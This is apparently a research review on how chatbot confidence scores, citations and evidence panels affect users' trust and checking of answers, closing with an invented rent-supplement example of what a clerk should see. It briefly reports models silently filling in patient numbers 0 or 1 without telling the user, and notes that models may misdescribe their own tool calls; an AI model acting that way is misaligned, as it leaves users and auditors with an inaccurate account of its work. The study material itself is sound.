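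Software also has to detect when the notice applies, and it could easily miss a case like the blood lead question. Users accustomed to warnings may assume that an answer without one is current. A notice that always shows the cutoff and whether the tool searched would avoid that problem, but it would also appear beside many answers that don't depend on recent information.

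## Which ways of showing confidence help people judge an answer?

A designer with a tested confidence score still has to choose how to show it. Suppose a chatbot answers "Applications close on March 1" and the score is 70%. The screen could show "70%," a label such as "medium confidence," or a hedged sentence ("I'm not sure, but I think applications close on March 1"). It could also highlight the date, which is probably the part in doubt.

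A confidence score can cover the whole answer, one step in the reasoning or a single word, and it can be visible all the time or only when the user asks. Researchers have tested many of these options, and their results often conflict. Few of the displays have clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What people think the number means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study how people interpret displays of a chatbot's confidence. All the participants lived in the United States and already used chatbots.

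The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

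These readings lead to different behavior. Someone who sees 85% as a probability knows that the answer may be wrong. Someone who sees it as a share of the content may expect a mostly correct answer with a few errors, and someone who sees it as proof that the answer was checked has no reason to look further. Even a well-calibrated score can therefore mislead people who aren't told what it measures. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed exact, though some found them vague without being told how the software had calculated them.

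In the survey of 1,000 adults, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what others had said on the topic. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many people would never see a score they had to ask for. A button might do better, since clicking it takes less effort than typing a request.

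### Labels, percentages and source icons

In the experiment, 5,151 people each studied a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

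Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed a high or low confidence label, the same information in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

Participants gave answers shown with high confidence an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. The same participants also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence shown therefore affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

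Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. This isolates the effect of the display, but following it couldn't have helped anyone judge the answers, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate score would help. The researchers also measured people's impressions without asking them to make any decisions.

The choice of indicator mattered little. Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. No two indicators differed reliably in perceived accuracy once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Source icons had the highest average, at 3.79, even though participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources.

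One reason may be that links made it seem, as one interviewee said, as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research." Interviewees also described sources as proof they could inspect, but some said they wouldn't open them when in a hurry. One had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Interviewees preferred short excerpts tied to particular claims, which would take less effort to check.

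Differences in trust between the indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs a confidence label. In ordinary use, people have to decide whether to trust an answer before they know if it is right, so the indicators may still matter.

Trust also fell further after a mistake when the display had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers may do better with conservative indicators, because people react harshly to confident mistakes. But people who saw high confidence tended to start with more trust, so their trust had further to fall. A score that is deliberately too low could also lead people to reject right answers.

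Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others. Warren and colleagues say confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions, but they found no significant evidence in the accuracy ratings that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the topic.

### Doubt in the chatbot's own words

In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedged sentences in an AI search tool that answered medical questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that people in that experiment relied less on wrong answers when the tool expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", and that impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a sentence of doubt also made people less likely to accept answers, though those answers may have been correct.

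A hedge stays with the answer when someone copies the text into an email, but it is less precise than a number. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in how they interpret phrases such as "very confident".

The tone of an answer can suggest confidence even without a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues studied the gap between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. If people are 80% confident in the answers and the model is 60% confident, the gap is 20 percentage points. They found that people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

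A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reports that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. The method is limited by how well the internal confidence score predicts accuracy.

### The whole answer, a step or a word

A single score for a long answer can't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help. They analyzed responses from 192 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had university degrees, and none had a medical job. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links below the answer or search Google before deciding.

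One group saw no scores. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model was less certain of, and could use a slider to hide the lighter shading.

| Scores shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right final answers |
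|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Word-level scores made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't make them more selective. People who saw the scores agreed with right answers 89% of the time, compared with 83% in the group without scores, and with wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 52%. The paper's table gives a larger difference for wrong answers, 58% compared with 47%.

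Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores reassured people. That is plausible, because many of the words in a fluent medical paragraph are easy to predict, so little of it would be shaded. But the words in a false sentence can also be easy to predict, so a lack of shading doesn't mean the claim is true.

The step-by-step diagram led participants to check outside sources less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

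People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The rate for wrong answers was about the same as the overall rate in the group without scores, so much of the reduction may have been in searches that weren't needed. Even so, their final answers were no more accurate.

None of the displays changed participants' accuracy significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues give two possible reasons: models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident, and the questions were hard. The whole-answer scores were more informative than the first reason would imply. The uncertainty bar showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Someone who reversed every answer with uncertainty above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right. Seven questions are too few to establish how good the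 score is, but participants who saw the bar still agreed with more than half of the wrong answers.

Checking didn't always help either. In one answer, the AI wrongly said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. One of its listed sources was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne," and "off-label" means a use the FDA hasn't approved. A participant who didn't know the term could have read the title and missed the contradiction. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling highly confident, but got only half the questions right. Some links were also broken.

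The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because each display also used a different scoring method and visual form. The bar showed a number the model gave, the diagram showed adjusted versions of such numbers, and the shading came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these pairings reflect how such scores work in practice. The experiment fairly compares three possible products, but the extra agreement could have come from the shading or from the token probabilities.

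### Highlighting or a general warning

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with two simpler changes: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, and an "implicit answer," in which the model's advice pointed toward an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. The tasks were questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and numerical estimation problems.

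The researchers measured how often people followed good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, by reducing both kinds of mistake. Highlighting and the implicit answer helped people reject bad advice. They also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

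None of the changes effectively improved appropriate reliance on the estimation problems. Reliance is harder to define there because a person can move partway toward the model's estimate. The usual measure is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first estimates 100, sees the model's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. Researchers must choose how far a person has to move toward the model's estimate to count as relying on it. When that threshold was high, highlighting significantly reduced reliance on good advice, which suggests that people were reluctant to adopt the model's estimate in full.

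The disclaimer's success is surprising because Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People who have seen such a warning many times may no longer notice it.

Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A notice about poor model fit could help similarly, if the developer has tested the tool well enough to know where it fails.

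### Showing people what to check

A confidence display can also help people decide which parts of a long text to check. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested colored underlines with 26 creative professionals who were developing climate stories with an AI assistant. The software compared each quotation with its source document and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one.

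The warnings were usually right. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were fabricated, misattributed or paraphrased. They did not report a similar check of those marked green, so the number of bad quotations the software missed is unknown.

Participants hovered over citations about six times as often with the underlines as without them, but nearly all of these hovers were on the underlined quotations, which were plain text in the other version. Hovers on the numbered citations, which appeared in both versions, fell from about 90 to 30. Participants hovered more often over low-confidence quotations than high-confidence ones, so the colors seemed to direct their attention.

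Participants also opened more source documents with the underlines (2.6 on average, compared with 1.8), but this difference could be due to chance. Their trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. The colored version also added links to the exact quotations and a map of the documents, so the colors may not have caused the increase.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens, a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer. It can flag a word, a sentence or an apparent contradiction between two sentences. For each item, it explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it, such as a web search.

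Eighteen people each worked on two texts, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same model that U-Lens used to score words and sentences. Participants had to prepare each text for a teammate and could check only five items.

| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
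| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Correct judgments after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The reductions in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgments was not. With U-Lens's help, nearly every item that participants checked contained a real error, but they didn't always recognize it, and more than a quarter of their judgments were still wrong.

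Some participants also worried that U-Lens might miss errors. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." The study was small, and all its participants were aged 18 to 26. It can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the explanations and suggestions.

Before building the tool, Mei and colleagues interviewed people, who wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and open the details when needed. One interviewee preferred scores to stay hidden until requested. None of the experiments described here compared a score that is always visible with the same score shown only on request, so they don't establish which is better.

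### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the quality of the scores. The labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment were assigned randomly, so people could gain nothing by following them, while the colored underlines marked quotations that were usually bad. Token probabilities may also measure the wrong thing. Warren and colleagues cite research in which programmers finished faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted. Programmers can act on that prediction, so it is more useful than knowing that another word was almost as likely.

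People also need a way to check the answer and enough knowledge to understand what they find. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a warning can prompt someone to work through the argument again. A person who doubts a claim about a drug has to find a reliable source and interpret it, which they can't do in an experiment that shows them only screenshots.

Studies also measure different things. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) and verification (checking it) from reliance. The step-by-step diagram reduced verification without changing agreement. Trust increased with the colored underlines, but the rise in opened sources was inconclusive, so whether the underlines count as a success depends on which of the two a study measures.

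These experiments also simplify how people use chatbots. Biswas and Lin point out that controlled studies establish the effects of particular cues, while everyday conversations mix them. A user may see a citation, a confident tone and a general warning in the same answer.

The share of wrong answers can also change the verdict on a display. For yes-or-no questions, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times r + (1 - a) \times (1 - w)$$

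where $a$ is the share of AI answers that are right, $r$ is the share of right answers the person accepts, and $w$ is the share of wrong answers the person accepts. The table applies this formula to the acceptance rates for the word-level scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, and assumes that those rates would stay the same with a more accurate AI.

| AI answers that are right | Human accuracy without scores | Human accuracy with word-level scores |
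|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| 90%, hypothetical | 79.3% | 84.0% |

When 50% of the chatbot's answers are right, the extra agreement has almost no effect on people's accuracy, because the gain from accepting more right answers nearly equals the loss from accepting more wrong ones. When 90% are right, it raises their accuracy by almost five percentage points, although they are no better at spotting errors. They would be more accurate still, at 90%, if they accepted every answer without looking at the scores.

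## Do people use sources to catch wrong answers?

A source can help people find the right answer, while a confidence score can only warn them that an answer may be wrong. But to use a source, people have to open it, find the relevant passage and understand it, and many never open it. The citation may still affect them, because a numbered link makes an answer look researched even if nobody follows it.

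### Trust in citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

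Some participants got relevant citations. Software found these by searching Google for the finished answer, so they had played no part in producing it, though participants couldn't have known that. Other participants got random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance.

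Ding and colleagues also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points above none. They don't report a test of that gap across all answers. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives it a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not measurably reduce trust compared with no citations.

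One likely reason is that few people looked at the sources. Participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, and some of those movements may have been accidental. In the group with five citations, 58% of people moved the mouse over a citation at least once, compared with 25% of those with one citation, but five citations are also easier to move over by accident.

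People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The experiment can't show why, because participants chose when to check. Ding and colleagues interpret the result as people checking answers they already doubted. Seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust, or more suspicious people may both check more and give lower ratings.

Participants' ratings of later answers did not fall significantly after they saw an irrelevant web address. This slightly favors the idea that people doubted the answers before they checked the citations, because ratings should have fallen if irrelevant addresses had damaged trust in the chatbot. A proper test would randomly assign some participants to check the citations.

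The experiment also didn't vary whether the answers were right, so it can show that citations reassure people but not whether they help anyone catch a mistake.

### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people use sources to catch wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow any links in the answer but weren't supposed to search the web.

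Some answers were a single sentence. Others added an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links to sources, or both. Each participant saw every format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
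| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = .002), but the researchers don't report a significant rise in agreement for right answers alone.

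The questions were unusually deceptive because the researchers had kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. This is why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer. Averaged over right and wrong answers, participants were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone and 52.6% with sources, compared with 50% for random guessing.

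Sources alone also aren't the best format for every chatbot. If the agreement rates in the table stayed the same, people would do better with both explanations and sources than with sources alone whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. They would accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but the extra right answers would outnumber the extra wrong ones.

The links seem to have reassured people as well as informed them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some had used the links to find the right answer, so they had good reason to feel confident. But participants opened a link in only 28% of these cases, so much of the increase probably came from just seeing the links.

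### What happened when people clicked

Participants clicked at least one link in about 26% of the cases where sources were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one on all four questions that came with sources.

| Theta's answer | Correct, no sources shown | Correct, sources shown but not clicked | Correct, source clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
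| Wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source were more likely to reject a wrong answer, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers they checked. The links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues found them mostly accurate, so bad sources probably don't explain most of these failures. Participants may have opened a page without finding the right passage, or found it and misunderstood it.

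People chose when to check, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so careful people may have been more likely both to click and to answer correctly. The comparison between answers with and without links doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the links at random.

People checked far more often when a researcher was watching. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud over a video call while they answered questions with ChatGPT. The participants checked the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided any. An office that tests a tool by observing its staff could therefore greatly overestimate how often they will open sources on an ordinary day.

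### Contradictions that readers can see

People can also catch a wrong answer without leaving the page if the answer contradicts itself. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see that only about half of South Americans live in Brazil.

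Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent. Park and colleagues also found that people were fairly good at noticing contradictions in a model's reasoning when asked to look for errors.

Kim and colleagues found these contradictions, rather than planting them, in 3 of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers. Because there were only three such questions, something else about them may have caused the difference. Most participants accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. Many wrong answers contain no contradiction, so a consistent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right.

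### Matching claims to evidence

A link to a whole paper leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does more of this searching for researchers who use a chatbot to read scientific papers. A language model first breaks the papers into separate claims, and software finds the passages that support each one. When the chatbot answers a question, the model also breaks the answer into claims and matches them to claims in the papers.

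The reader can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence. A side panel lists relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out. A bar shows how many of these claims the answer includes. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions because they point only to sources for what the answer says.

A red label can appear even when the chatbot has made no error, because a short answer has to leave things out and the software can miss claims when it reads the papers. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the software recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, and on another dataset 62%. The researchers acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether a claim marked as unsupported is the chatbot's error or one the software missed in the papers.

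Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tried PaperTrail on texts about Mars exploration. One task was to edit a model's draft summary of four papers, and the other was to edit a draft that defended one of the papers against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface also made checking fairly easy, since clicking a highlighted sentence showed the exact source text.

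Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{word-level edits}}{\text{word count of the longer text}}$$

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The calculation ignores common words such as "the" but keeps words such as "not."

| Average result | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
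| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (p = .015), but they didn't edit its drafts more. More than half mentioned time pressure, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

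Some of the lost trust may have come from irritation with the tool rather than from noticing more errors. PaperTrail was significantly less usable, and with both interfaces, people who found the tool harder to use also trusted the model less. New questions took around 90 seconds to answer, and one participant found the screen cluttered on a small laptop.

The editing score is also a weak measure of checking, because someone who verifies every claim and finds the draft correct will make no more edits than someone who never reads it. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to test its accuracy. The researchers didn't assess whether the edited texts were more accurate, so people may have made better corrections with PaperTrail without making more of them. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

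### What people do in ordinary chats

Experiments give people a question and ask for a judgment. Biswas and Lin instead studied people using chatbots for their own purposes. They analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared online and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release.

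A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, which Biswas and Lin call qualifying pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly questioned the answer, either by checking it ("What is your source?") or by challenging it with an objection or correction. In the rest, the user went ahead without doing either.

Software flagged wording that appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but found a written web address in only 1.33%. A person reviewed a small sample of the flagged wording and found that about a third of it did not appeal to authority. Correcting for that lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share of answers with a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address.

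Exported conversations can lose links, so these figures don't show how many answers displayed links on the user's screen. The Perplexity and Grok exports kept sources in separate fields, but the ChatGPT and Gemini exports had no such fields. Even in the Perplexity exports, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no saved source. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contained a web address in their text, but when Kim and colleagues used Perplexity to prepare their experiment, each answer came with 5 to 10 sources.

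The logs also don't record whether users clicked a link or searched elsewhere. A user who opens the source, confirms the answer and continues the conversation counts as accepting it without question. One who finds an error on another website and never returns isn't in the data, because the researchers included only answers that received a reply. The 28.7% therefore measures only questioning that appears in the conversation, and the share of answers that people checked in any way could be quite different.

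Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when the user first asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%). One reason may be that running a chatbot's code often shows whether it works, while a mistake in a cover letter may never be noticed.

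Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that contained a web address. The links may not be the cause, because chatbots may give more links on disputed subjects or to users who have already asked for evidence.

Questioning a chatbot's answer doesn't necessarily lead to better information either, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants answered each question twice, the second time with suggested follow-up prompts such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Like agreement between sampled answers, repetition shows only that the model is consistent.

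### The cost of checking

Much of this behavior makes sense if people weigh the benefit of checking against the time and effort it takes. A simple version of the rule is to check an answer when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the harm from acting on the wrong answer, and $c$ is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as $L$. People have to guess the first three, and how a chatbot presents an answer can influence their guesses.

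An explanation can make an error seem less likely without making it easier to detect, which Blanchard and colleagues suggest is why explanations and sources have different effects. A source reduces the work of checking an answer, while an explanation may just make the answer feel complete. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study clicked links slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

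Each experiment fits this account. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people could check a source by moving the mouse, but they saw only a web address, which rarely shows whether an answer is right. Kim and colleagues' links led to useful pages, but people who clicked them spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. PaperTrail showed the evidence on screen, but its users had to learn a crowded interface while working to a deadline.

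Not checking sources can be reasonable. People who clicked a link rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, while those who didn't rejected 24.2%. Suppose clicking caused that whole difference and takes an extra minute. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person would spend about 80 minutes clicking links to catch one additional error. Few people would do that for trivia about Brazil, but a clinician looking up doses might.

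Designers can make sources easier to check by quoting the relevant passage, so that readers don't have to open the page and search for it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they preferred short excerpts tied to particular claims. But the excerpt has to cover the whole claim, which the one in the Claude Shannon example didn't.

A link to the exact place in a document also saves readers from searching for the passage and lets them see the text around it. None of these experiments tested such links by themselves. The storytelling tool combined them with colored underlines and other changes.

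Showing evidence beside each claim suits long answers because the reader can see which claims have support. But PaperTrail's results suggest starting with less detail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose showing simple source links for straightforward questions and keeping the full breakdown for complex or disputed ones. They also suggest opening with a summary, such as the bar, that people can expand. Preparing the evidence in advance would help too, since a 90-second wait makes checking take longer.

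Short quotations make an answer quicker to check, but they can leave out context the reader needs to check it properly. One PaperTrail participant observed that language models themselves often go wrong by "stripping context." A quotation should therefore link to the paragraph it came from, so that a reader with doubts can see what was left out.

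## What does an operator need to see to decide whether to rely on an answer?

Checking an answer takes time, so an operator needs to know when to do it and what to look for. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most explanation tools describe how a model works, while users want to know whether they can trust a specific output.

An operator can use an answer now, check it first, or stop using the tool for that kind of question. Information is worth showing if it could change that choice.

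### Use it, check it or stop asking

In this invented example, a city pays a rent supplement to people who have lived there for a year, have an income below a limit, hold the lease in their own name and receive no other housing benefit. A benefits clerk asks the office's chatbot whether an applicant qualifies. It replies, "Yes, she qualifies. Her household of two has a monthly income of $2,310, which is below the $2,400 limit."

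Each condition can be met, not met or unknown, and the applicant qualifies only if all four are met:

$$\text{qualifies} = C_1 \land C_2 \land C_3 \land C_4$$

If any condition is unmet, the result is "no." If none is unmet but at least one is unknown, the result is "unknown." The applicant's file confirms the first three conditions, but nobody has filled in the field for other housing benefits. The chatbot treated the empty field as proof that she gets none, when it should have answered "unknown."

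To use the answer now, the clerk needs to see support for all four conditions in the case file and the current rules. The income figures cover only one of them. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) points out that a final decision doesn't reveal which evidence it depended on. The paper's model, trained to judge whether a piece of evidence was critical in rule-based cases, was right 68% of the time, which is too unreliable for choosing what a clerk sees. For a simple written rule, ordinary software can apply the logic above once someone has established whether each condition is met.

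If the clerk needs to check something first, the screen should show her what to check. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, requires that any decision to defer specify the evidence that would most reduce the uncertainty. In this case, the clerk needs to find out whether the applicant receives another housing benefit. A general reminder to verify important information could lead the clerk to recheck the income figures, which were right. If the applicant's income were $2,600, the empty field wouldn't matter, because she would be ineligible either way.

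Stopping is a decision about a whole group of questions, so one good or bad answer is weak evidence for it. The office can compare the average cost of a question with and without the tool:

$$\text{with the tool} = t + c + e_T L, \qquad \text{by hand} = h + e_H L$$

Here $t$ is the time it takes to ask and read the answer, $c$ is the time spent checking it, and $h$ is the time it takes to work out the answer by hand. The shares of answers that are still wrong are $e_T$ with the tool and $e_H$ by hand, and $L$ is the time lost to each error. Suppose asking takes 1 minute, checking takes 6, working by hand takes 10, and each error adds two hours of work. If 4% of checked answers and 2% of those worked out by hand are wrong, a question takes 11.8 minutes on average with the tool and 12.4 by hand. If 8% of checked answers are wrong, the average with the tool rises to 16.6 minutes, and the office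 should stop using it for these questions. Counting only staff time leaves out the harm to an applicant who wrongly loses her rent money, which is a reason to give accuracy more weight.

### The record behind the answer

A full record of the clerk's question might look like this.

| Entry | Record for this answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version released August 12, 2026; answer written October 6, 2026 |
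| Instructions in force | Office instructions, version 14, including "Answer in two sentences"; the provider's own instructions are hidden from the office |
| Searches | "rent supplement conditions" and "rent supplement income limit," both in the office's collection of rules |
| Passages found | Section 3 (conditions) and section 5 (income limits), in force since July 1, 2026 |
| Passages not found | The list of programs that count as other housing benefits, which section 3 mentions |
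| Tool calls | Lookup of case 4471: two people, $2,310 a month, resident since March 2024, lease in her name, "other housing benefits" empty |
| Claims with support | Residence, income, lease |
| Claims without support | No other housing benefit |
| Confidence and its basis | 92%, stated by the model; in the office's test, 37 of 44 answers with at least 90% were right |
| Past accuracy | 41 of 50 rent-supplement cases right: 33 of 34 with complete files, 8 of 16 with an empty field |

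The chatbot's two sentences mention the household's size, its income and the limit. The sources support all three, so a program that checked only those statements would find nothing wrong. The unsupported claim is in the word "qualifies," so the program also has to check the conditions in the rule.

A tool call is a model's request to another program, such as a case database. Software should log each call as it happens, because a model that describes its calls afterwards may get them wrong. The log needs to include both the details the model sent and the result it got back. If the model looked up case 4417 instead of 4471, the income in the answer could match the database result but belong to another person.

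Models do make mistakes of this kind. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested six language models in an assistant that answers questions about a program for predicting heart disease. In 34 of the 343 test requests, the user had left out a necessary detail, such as the patient's number. The best models handled 91% of those 34 requests correctly, and GPT-5.4 mini handled half. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without telling the user. The assistant lists its tool calls beside each reply, so an attentive user could notice the wrong number.

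The assistant's design also keeps the model from misreporting results, because software displays each result in a fixed template and never sends it back to the model. But this means the model can't draw conclusions from the results, so the clerk would get the case file and the rules side by side and have to decide for herself whether the applicant qualifies.

### What belongs on the screen

The clerk doesn't need the whole record for every case. The table sorts the record into three layers by who can act on each item and when.

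| Information | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions with and without support | Beside the answer | They determine whether she can use the answer and what she should check |
| Case number and date of the rules | Beside the answer | She can spot a wrong case or an old rule in a second |
| Past accuracy on similar cases | Beside the answer | A record of 8 out of 16 is reason enough not to use the answer unchecked |
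| Passages and case-file entries | On request | She needs them only when she checks a claim |
| Searches, missing passages and tool calls | On request | They help her find out what went wrong and where to look next |
| Stated confidence, with its test results | On request | It adds little once she knows that a field is empty |
| Model version and full instructions | Kept for audit | She can't act on them, but an auditor can compare answers from before and after a change |
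| Her decision and any later correction | Kept for audit | The office needs both to calculate the tool's accuracy |

The text beside the answer could then read, "The tool can't confirm eligibility for case 4471. The case meets three of the four conditions, but the field for other housing benefits is empty. The tool applied the rules in force since July 1, 2026. In tests, it was right in 8 of 16 cases with an empty field."

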